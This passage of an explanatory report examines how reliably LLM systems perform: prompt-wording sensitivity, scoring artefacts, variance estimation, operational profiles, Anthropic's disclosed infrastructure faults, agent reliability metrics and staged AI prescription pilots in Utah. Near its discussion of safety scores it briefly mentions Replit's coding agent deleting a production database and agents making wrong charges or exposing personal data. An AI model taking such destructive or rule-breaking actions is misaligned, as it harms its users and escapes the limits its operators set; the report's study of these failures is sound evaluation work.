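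The table shows how many percentage points accuracy dropped under the most harmful version of each kind of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
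| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic because the worst of several versions may partly reflect bad luck. Even so, a developer who tried only paraphrases would find Llama-3.1-8B very robust, although meaningless padding could lower its score by more than 20 points. Asking Claude to reason step by step raised its accuracy, but the average drop caused by three changes to words shrank only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

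Romanou and colleagues also used the law of total variance to split the variance in right-or-wrong scores into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for about half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. If a model is right 90% of the time, its total variance is 0.09. A quarter of that is the variance between versions that would result if the model got 9% of the questions right in half their versions and wrong in the other half, while its scores on the remaining questions stayed the same across versions.

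However, each model answered each version only once, so differences in its answers across versions include ordinary variation between trials. The researchers therefore treat their figure as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

Other measurements find much smaller effects. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried four prompts on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. Wording accounted for only 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average. Romanou and colleagues, by contrast, attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU to changes in the prompt.

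The results conflict less than they appear to. Messing's prompts had no typos or padding. Also, the 2.7% applies to an average over 200 questions, where flipped answers largely cancel out, while the larger share applies to single questions.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour painting out of the rain first, and ran each version four times on four models. Paraphrasing did not reliably change the share of responses that put the living subject first in any model. This is good evidence that the study's overall conclusions don't depend on its exact phrasing, though answers to individual dilemmas could still have changed in opposite directions.

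### When the scoring rule creates the variation

Besides hiding real differences, as the Canberra rule did, a scoring rule can record a difference between answers that mean the same thing. If a program looks for "(B)" and a new prompt leads the model to write "the second option" instead, the score falls from 1 to 0.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the reported prompt sensitivity. They ran seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, using greedy decoding. They scored the answers with the usual automatic rules and then with a judge model that compared each answer's meaning with that of the reference answer.

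The biggest change was for Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points under the usual rule, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, and half a point with the judge. The ranking of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the automatic rule already accepted equivalent expressions, accuracy varied little across templates with either method.

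Similarly, a fifth prompt in Messing's test left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses hit the length limit before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this prompt, but scoring the unfinished responses as wrong would have raised the share of uncertainty due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

Some sensitivity to wording remains when people score the answers by meaning. Hua and colleagues had human annotators check answers to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong across the templates. For graduate science questions, the figure was only 52%.

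Changing the prompt template changed whether Gemma-2 answered correctly on 14% of the sampled school science questions, although its accuracy on the full set had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point across templates. Sensitivity to wording is therefore an artefact of scoring mainly when results are averaged. Scoring by meaning makes a benchmark score trustworthy across wordings, but the answer to an individual question can still depend on the wording.

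However, if a product passes the model's output to a program that accepts only "(B)", the answer "the second option" is a real failure, and the test should use the product's own parser.

### Neighbouring questions

In *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson changed the task slightly instead of the wording. They wrote 60 programming questions with blanks for numbers or characters. One asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list from one position to another. Filling in a question's blanks in 100 ways gives a "neighbourhood" of 100 questions that should be about equally hard.

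Each of 22 models answered all 6,000 questions ten times, five at the default temperature and five at zero, giving 1.32 million responses. A program ran the code on prepared tests, then compared the code's results with those of a correct solution on random inputs.

The table sorts the 60 neighbourhoods by result. "Occasional failures" means that some responses were wrong but every question got at least one right answer. "Blocked questions" means that at least one question failed all five times while others succeeded.

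| Model | Temperature | All right | Occasional failures | Blocked questions | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | default | 13 | 26 | 19 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 26 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | default | 18 | 11 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 27 | 3 | 27 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | default | 7 | 28 | 22 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0 | 27 | 0 | 28 | 5 |

Lowering the temperature removed most of the neighbourhoods with only occasional failures, but not those with blocked questions. Repeated answers to the same question became more alike, but the model still did better on some neighbouring questions than on others.

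For one question, Llama-3.1-405B had to write a function that counts the rectangular blocks of exactly p numbers in a table. With p = 107, it wrote a correct program all five times at its default temperature. With p = 111, it failed all five times, once because the program counted only nonzero numbers. The score variance was zero for both values of p. A developer who tested only 107 would have had no reason to suspect a problem, and nothing about the task explains why 111 should be harder.

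Some questions may be blocked by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of success on each question, about three questions in a neighbourhood of 100 will fail five times in a row. At temperature zero, where the runs are nearly copies, five failures may be little more evidence than one. More trials on the blocked questions at the default temperature would distinguish chance from a real gap. These models are two generations old, and newer ones probably solve more of the neighbourhoods completely.

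### Several prompts, several trials each

A developer can measure variance across trials and across wordings by writing m wordings of a request and running each k times. Let s_ij be the score of trial j on wording i, s̄_i the average score for wording i, and s̄ the average of all the scores.

1. For each wording, compute Σ_j (s_ij − s̄_i)² / (k − 1). The average of these values, W, estimates the variance within wordings.
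2. Compute M = Σ_i (s̄_i − s̄)² / (m − 1), the variance between the observed averages.
3. Subtract W/k from M to get B, the estimated variance between wordings. If the result is negative, use zero.

The subtraction is needed because each average comes from only k trials, so the averages would differ a little by chance even if wording had no effect. Dividing by k − 1 and m − 1 corrects for measuring distances from averages computed from the same data. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation to separate differences between texts from differences between the language models that score them.

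Here is an invented data set with five wordings of one question and four trials of each.

| Wording | Scores | Average | Variance within the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 0.250 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| E | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.333 |

The overall average is 0.65. The average variance within a wording, W, is (0.250 + 0.333)/5 = 0.117. The squared distances of the five wordings' averages from 0.65 add up to 0.70, so the variance of those averages, M, is 0.70/4 = 0.175. Subtracting the part due to sampling leaves a variance between wordings, B, of 0.175 − 0.117/4 = 0.146. Differences between wordings thus make up about 56% of the total variance of 0.263. Three of the five wordings have no variance, so a developer who picked one at random would have a 60% chance of seeing no variation across these four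 trials. Five wordings give only a rough estimate of B, but they do show that one wording isn't representative.

### Why new prompts usually tell more than repeats

If the wordings are a random sample of those in use, the variance of the overall average is

B/m + W/(mk).

More repeats reduce only W/(mk), whereas more wordings reduce both terms. With the estimates from the example, 20 trials give these standard errors:

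| Design | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 20 trials | 0.39 |
| 5 wordings, 4 trials each | 0.19 |
| 10 wordings, 2 trials each | 0.14 |
| 20 wordings, 1 trial each | 0.11 |

In the five-wording design, doubling the trials per wording, to 40 in total, would lower the standard error only from 0.19 to 0.18. Dividing the 40 trials among ten wordings instead would lower it to 0.13.

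For a fixed total of n trials, the variance of the average is (kB + W)/n, where k is the number of trials per wording, B is the variance between wordings, and W is the variance between trials of the same wording. One trial per wording therefore gives the most precise average if wording matters at all. But W and B can't be separated with single trials, which limits the results of Romanou and colleagues. Two trials per wording are enough for a first estimate of both.

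Somebody also has to write each new wording and check that the meaning is the same. If this takes as much work as running c trials, the best number of trials per wording is about √(cW/B). In the example W/B is 0.8, so the best number is two if preparing a wording takes as much work as five trials, and four if it takes as much as 20.

The same reasoning applies to new questions, which often matter more than new wordings. On MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty in Messing's estimates. Messing also compared plans that used the same number of calls. Running each question three times with one prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan, based on a small pilot, that added questions first and then wordings.

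*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured how much repeated runs can reduce the uncertainty in average scores on a programming benchmark. Depending on the model, between 59% and 95% of the variance in scores was between tasks, which repeats can't reduce. Even unlimited repeats would therefore shrink the standard error of a single-run average by at most 23% for one model and by under 3% for another.

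Repeats are more useful when a developer compares two models on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the effect of difficulty cancels out, leaving mostly variation between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this variation was usually the larger part of the noise in such comparisons. On a programming test with 164 questions, comparing the models question by question reduced the smallest difference that would typically count as significant from 11 points to 8, and also averaging many runs reduced it to between 2 and 4.

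Open-ended tasks can need more repeats too. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), models suggested unusual uses for plastic bottles. Variation among outputs from the same model and prompt accounted for 11% to 34% of the total variance, so someone comparing one output per prompt could easily mistake chance for an effect of wording.

The estimate of B applies only to the kinds of wording tested. Many studies have a language model write the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may make questions easier by standardising their language. The kind of change mattered in their own results, where paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by less than half a point and changes to words lowered it by more than six. A developer with a log of real requests can sample wordings from it, typos included, in proportion to how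 often users write them. If a program fills in a fixed template and no user types anything, the instructions never vary in use, so the developer should vary the values that go into the template instead.

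## From a simulated test to production use

Besides wording, the fifth premise covers the mix of requests, the data that comes with them, the tools and servers behind the model, and the model version, all of which can differ between a test and real use. A change in any of these can raise the failure rate, and a hundred identical trials under the old conditions won't predict it.

### One system, two failure rates

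The failure rate is p = Σ π(x) f(x), where f(x) is the chance of failure on input x and π(x) is how often that input arrives. The system largely determines f(x), but its users determine π(x), the operational profile. A failure rate therefore depends on both the system and the operational profile.

Suppose two teams use the same incident-response assistant, which fails if it recommends the wrong remedy. The numbers are invented.

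| Kind of outage | Failure rate | Share of team A's outages | Share of team B's outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty release | 2% | 80% | 20% |
| Overloaded database | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Network fault | 40% | 5% | 50% |

For team A, p is 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 5.1%. For team B it is 23.4%. If outages are independent, the probability that the assistant gets ten in a row right is 59% for team A and 7% for team B. Someone who tested only faulty releases, as in Drammeh's single scenario, would report a failure rate of 2%, which is too low for both teams.

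If nobody knows a team's mix of outages, p could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. If kinds of outage that nobody tested make up 5% of the team's outages, the true rate could also be up to five percentage points higher than the tests suggest. Zhao points out that testers can reweight their results to match real use, but this can't make up for missing observations.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compute the sum in levels. They group tasks into subdomains, such as basic Python and data-science Python, and subdomains into domains, such as coding and reasoning. Each level has its own usage weights. Results in one subdomain also shift the estimates for others in the same domain, which helps when some kinds of request have few tests. The assessor enters a range of prior beliefs instead of a single one, so the statistical model returns a band of estimates. A wide band means the conclusion still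 depends heavily on those beliefs.

Estimating a model's success rate in production requires less knowledge of its users when the model scores similarly on each type of task. The two mixes of reading tasks that give GPT-4o success rates of 87% and 59% would give Claude Sonnet 4.5 rates of 89% and 85%, because Claude scored 90% and 84% on the two tests. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no data on real use, so they set their main weights by the number of questions in each benchmark, and they warn that such weights don't suit real deployments. A company with request logs can set better weights by counting how many requests of each type it receives.

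### What a simulation holds fixed

A simulation usually fixes conditions that vary in production. The table lists six of them.

| Condition | In a typical simulation | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | One format, chosen by the tester | An upgrade renames a field or changes "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" |
| Missing data | Every relevant fact is present | A dashboard is down, or a log stops halfway |
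| Users | None, or a language model that plays one | People give wrong details, change their minds or walk away |
| Tool faults | Every call succeeds | Calls time out, hit rate limits or return half a reply |
| Server load | Light and steady | Heavy at some hours, on several kinds of hardware |
| Model updates | One version throughout | The provider changes the model, its instructions or the server software |

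In Drammeh's simulated outage, the share of failed logins and the database load were always available. During a real outage, the monitoring system may fail too. The best response might then be to ask for the missing figures, but 116 repetitions with complete data can't show whether the LLM system would ask or guess.

Some failures occur only when certain conditions combine. Even if each of the six conditions had only two states, there would be 64 combinations, and a simulation that fixes all six covers only one of them, however many trials it runs.

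### Faults that Anthropic's own evaluations missed

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's explanation. Three separate faults had overlapped:

- An error in how the service routed requests, related to the context window (the amount of text a model can take in), affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.
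- A wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted some outputs. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about four days and Sonnet 4 for about nine.
- A compiler bug affected the step that selects the most probable tokens. It disrupted Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

These faults were in the infrastructure around the models, so a developer who tested on unaffected servers could have seen stable, correct outputs while other users got bad ones. Even in the worst hour, there was a 17% chance that the routing error would affect none of ten independent requests to Sonnet 4.

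In its analysis, Anthropic wrote that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025). One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result can therefore miss a fault that makes the work slower or more erratic. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems had occurred. InfoQ reports that Anthropic planned more sensitive evaluations, run in more places, and better tools for investigating users' complaints.

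Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a later fault in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that appeared only after a particular sequence of events. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the agent's old reasoning once, to save time. A bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it had made its choices. The change that introduced the bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Engineers needed over a week to find the cause.

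Someone who starts every trial in a fresh session would never trigger this bug, however many trials they ran, because no session would sit idle for an hour. That April, Anthropic also told the agent to keep its messages short. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

These cases show that a well-resourced developer with many tests can miss faults that its users notice. Because they come from one company's disclosures, we can't tell from them how common such faults are.

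### Twelve metrics for agents

Rabanser and colleagues have made the broadest attempt so far to measure how agents behave when conditions vary. They surveyed aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, found four recurring concerns, and turned these into twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
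| | Action types | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompts | The same ratio after paraphrasing |
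| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a broken rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web browsing, files and code. τ-bench simulates customer service, with a language model as the customer. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after other researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50. Each agent attempted every task five times at temperature zero, so that any variation would come from sources such as rounding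 and server load. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so they ran at their providers' default settings.

Over the two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to use the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order, and on GAIA their costs varied widely.

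Most agents were robust to tool faults and new data formats, but paraphrasing hurt some models much more than others. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy from paraphrasing on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA, perhaps because a slightly different reading of the question can start a completely different web search.

Newer models, especially Claude models, estimated their average success rate more accurately than older ones, but improved less at identifying which tasks they had failed. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance for choosing which answers to trust, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, some of the most recent models did worse at this than earlier ones.

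Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Most violations were counted as mild or moderate, partly because of how the scale was divided. In the prompt for the judge model, GPT-4o, scores from 6 to 8 out of 10 meant "high" severity, with exposed personal data as an example, but the harm metric counted them as medium.

### Why small models looked consistent

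Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so its runs diverge more.

The metric may also contribute. If an agent succeeds in a share p̂ of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p̂ − 1)². Five failures out of five score 1, the same as five successes, while four successes out of five score only 0.36. A weak model that always fails a task therefore scores higher than a stronger one that usually solves it. Rabanser and colleagues mention this effect when they discuss models that became more consistent on harder tasks. Temperature is another possible cause, because the small models ran at temperature zero while many of the larger ones were reasoning models at default settings.

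The robustness ratios can similarly be high when accuracy is low. An agent that solves 10% of tasks both with and without tool faults gets a perfect score for fault robustness. The metrics are meant to be independent of capability, so a buyer would need to see the accuracy next to them.

### Why safety is not part of the average

The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves well in 99% of tasks and causes serious harm in the other 1% would get a safety score of 0.99, which would raise almost any average. They recommend treating safety as a hard requirement that good scores on the other dimensions can't offset.

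Even the separate safety score can hide the difference between rare serious harm and more frequent mild violations. The score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where low severity counts as 0.25 and high severity as 1. Serious harm in 1% of tasks therefore gives 0.99, and so do mild violations in 4% of tasks. A company that could accept the mild violations but not the serious ones has to look at compliance and harm separately.

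The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. They used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. The choice of metrics is partly subjective. Products that need a higher temperature may be less consistent than these tests suggest. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their metrics could have warned of known failures, such as Replit's coding agent deleting a production database, but they didn't test those systems.

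The scores also aren't failure probabilities in the classical sense. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so it has no agreed operational profile. Zhao prefers to keep the classical definition and do the harder modelling. Which approach is practical depends on the product. A company can count the kinds of billing dispute its customers bring, but it would struggle to count the kinds of situation faced by an agent that does anything a user asks on the open web.

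### What a service-level agreement needs

Suppose the service-level agreement Drammeh had in mind promised that "in each calendar month, at least 98% of briefs will arrive within two minutes and name a remedy that the engineer on duty accepts."

To sign this agreement, the provider needs to know the failure rate on the customer's own outages, as judged by the customer's engineers, and how long the slowest runs take, because a run like the 67-minute one that Drammeh excluded would break the promise. Many agreements also cover availability, the share of time the service is up, which Rabanser and colleagues leave out of their metrics because it depends on the servers more than on the agent. Zero variance in a word-matching score on one simulated outage doesn't provide any of these figures.

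The provider also needs a margin between the true failure rate and the promised limit. If the customer has 100 outages a month and the true failure rate is exactly 2%, more than two briefs will fail in about 32% of months. At a true rate of 1%, the provider would still break the promise in about 8% of months, or roughly once a year. These figures assume independent failures, but a fault like the ones at Anthropic can cause many failures in the same month.

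Finally, the evidence has to be strong enough to show that the failure rate is acceptable. In Zhao's customer-support example, the highest acceptable rate is 2.5%. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but its upper confidence limit is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance. About 12 failures in 670 independent conversations would give those figures. At the same observed rate, the provider would need about 1,500 conversations to bring the upper confidence limit below 2.5%.

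### What simulation is good for

A defender of simulation could reply that nobody should try an untested assistant on a real outage. A simulated outage costs little to run, and no customer suffers if the advice is wrong. Testers can also repeat a rare event, such as the loss of a whole data centre, as often as they like.

Simulation is particularly useful for rejecting bad systems. If one kind of request makes up a share π of real use and the system fails on it with probability f, then

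πf ≤ p ≤ 1 − π(1 − f).

Suppose network faults make up 5% of a team's outages. If the assistant fails on all of them, p is at least 5%, so a team that needs a failure rate below 1% can reject it without further testing. If the assistant succeeds on all of them, the team knows only that p is at most 95%. A realistic simulation of one scenario can therefore rule out an assistant but can't show that it is reliable enough. An apparent failure may also come from an error in the test. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks had errors, so some apparent failures there were probably caused by the test.

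Simulation also suits regression testing, in which developers rerun old tests after an update to see whether anything broke. Fixed conditions help here because a change in the results is then likely to come from the update.

Zhao distinguishes these uses from a claim about reliability. In debug testing, engineers look for failures so they can fix the causes, and they rightly choose difficult or suspicious cases. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in use and estimate how often it will fail. Zhao compares the two to driving lessons and a driving test.

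The number of faults found in debug testing is a poor guide to the failure rate. In a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, which Zhao cites, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

### Stages between a simulation and full use

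Developers can add real conditions a few at a time, so that early failures do little harm.

| Stage | What it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Varied scenarios | Different requests, formats and gaps in the data | Situations that nobody thought of |
| Fault injection | Tool errors and recovery from them | The real frequency and combination of faults |
| Shadow running | Real requests and data | The effects of the system's own actions |
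| Supervised use | Real actions and users' reactions | Use without a person checking each action |
| Limited release | Unsupervised use by a small group | Very rare failures |

Testing on varied scenarios comes first because Drammeh's 116 trials all used the same outage. They provide little more evidence than a single trial would about how the system will handle new outages.

Rabanser and colleagues used fault injection, which means causing errors on purpose, and gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault. Timeouts, server errors and rate limits made up three-quarters of the faults. But in their published code, the software around the tool retries up to three times before it passes the error on, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Errors reach the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so in a task with ten calls, the agent would meet at least one error about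 19% of the time. This low error rate may be one reason why nearly all the models did well. A developer whose tools fail more often should test with more errors that reach the agent.

Drammeh recommended shadow running, a pilot in which the system answers real requests but nobody acts on the answers. At 100 incidents a month, two to four weeks would cover roughly 50 to 100 incidents. If there were no failures, that would rule out failure rates above about 6% with 50 incidents, or 3% with 100. This limit is no tighter than the one from the 116 simulated trials, but it applies to the team's actual mix of outages. However, reviewers can't see what would have happened if someone had followed the advice.

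In supervised use, a person approves each action. This limits the harm, but Zhao cites a study in which people overlooked some of the models' wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. If an agent is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 2% of the actions are still wrong. Removing the reviewer would raise that rate fivefold. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own.

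A limited release then exposes a small share of users to the unsupervised system. After the faults in Claude Code, Anthropic said it would release risky changes gradually, with "soak periods" in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more users. It also said more of its staff would use the exact version customers have.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is gathering evidence in stages on AI systems that prescribe medicine. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin.

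*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The table shows which error rates a record without errors would rule out at the end of each of the first two stages, at 95% confidence.

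| Patients without an error | Highest remaining error rate | Errors in 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | about 60 |

These limits assume that the physician notices every error. If the physician notices 80% of them, finding no errors in 500 patients would rule out only error rates above about 0.75%. If the physician notices every error and finds one among the 500, the limit would rise from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

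Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on how much harm a wrong prescription can do. The short list of topical treatments limits that harm. A clean record of this size could not show that the harm is limited, because a serious error that affects one patient in 10,000 would have a 95% chance of not appearing among the first 500.

Reviewing the first 500 patients would also provide little evidence about rare kinds of patient. For example, some acne treatments are unsuitable during pregnancy. If one patient in 100 is pregnant, the first 500 would include about five such patients, and correct decisions for all five would still be consistent with a 45% error rate among pregnant patients. To estimate that rate more precisely, the company could test many simulated pregnant patients, or the physician could keep reviewing such cases after the 500th patient.

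In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions since January 2026. The pilot checks each class of drug separately. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician has to check the first 250 renewals in each class, and then about 10% of renewals at random. If the first 250 checks in a class find no errors, they rule out an error rate above 1.2% for that class, even if the mix of drugs changes later. If the 250 renewals were instead spread over ten classes, each class would have about 25, and the limit for each would be 11%.

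Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). At that rate, 250 renewals would include two or three disagreements on average, and 8% of such batches would include none. A staged plan therefore needs a rule for handling disagreements and someone to decide whether the physician or the system was right.

Randomly checking 10% of renewals finds one error in ten on average. If the error rate rose to 1% after an update, a check would find the first error after about 1,000 renewals on average, and by then about ten patients would have received a wrong renewal. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot in April 2026.

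Updates also affect how much of an error-free record still counts. If Nolla replaced its model after the 300th patient, only the next 200 would be direct evidence about the new version. Having no errors by the 500th patient would then rule out only error rates above 1.5%, instead of those above 0.6%.
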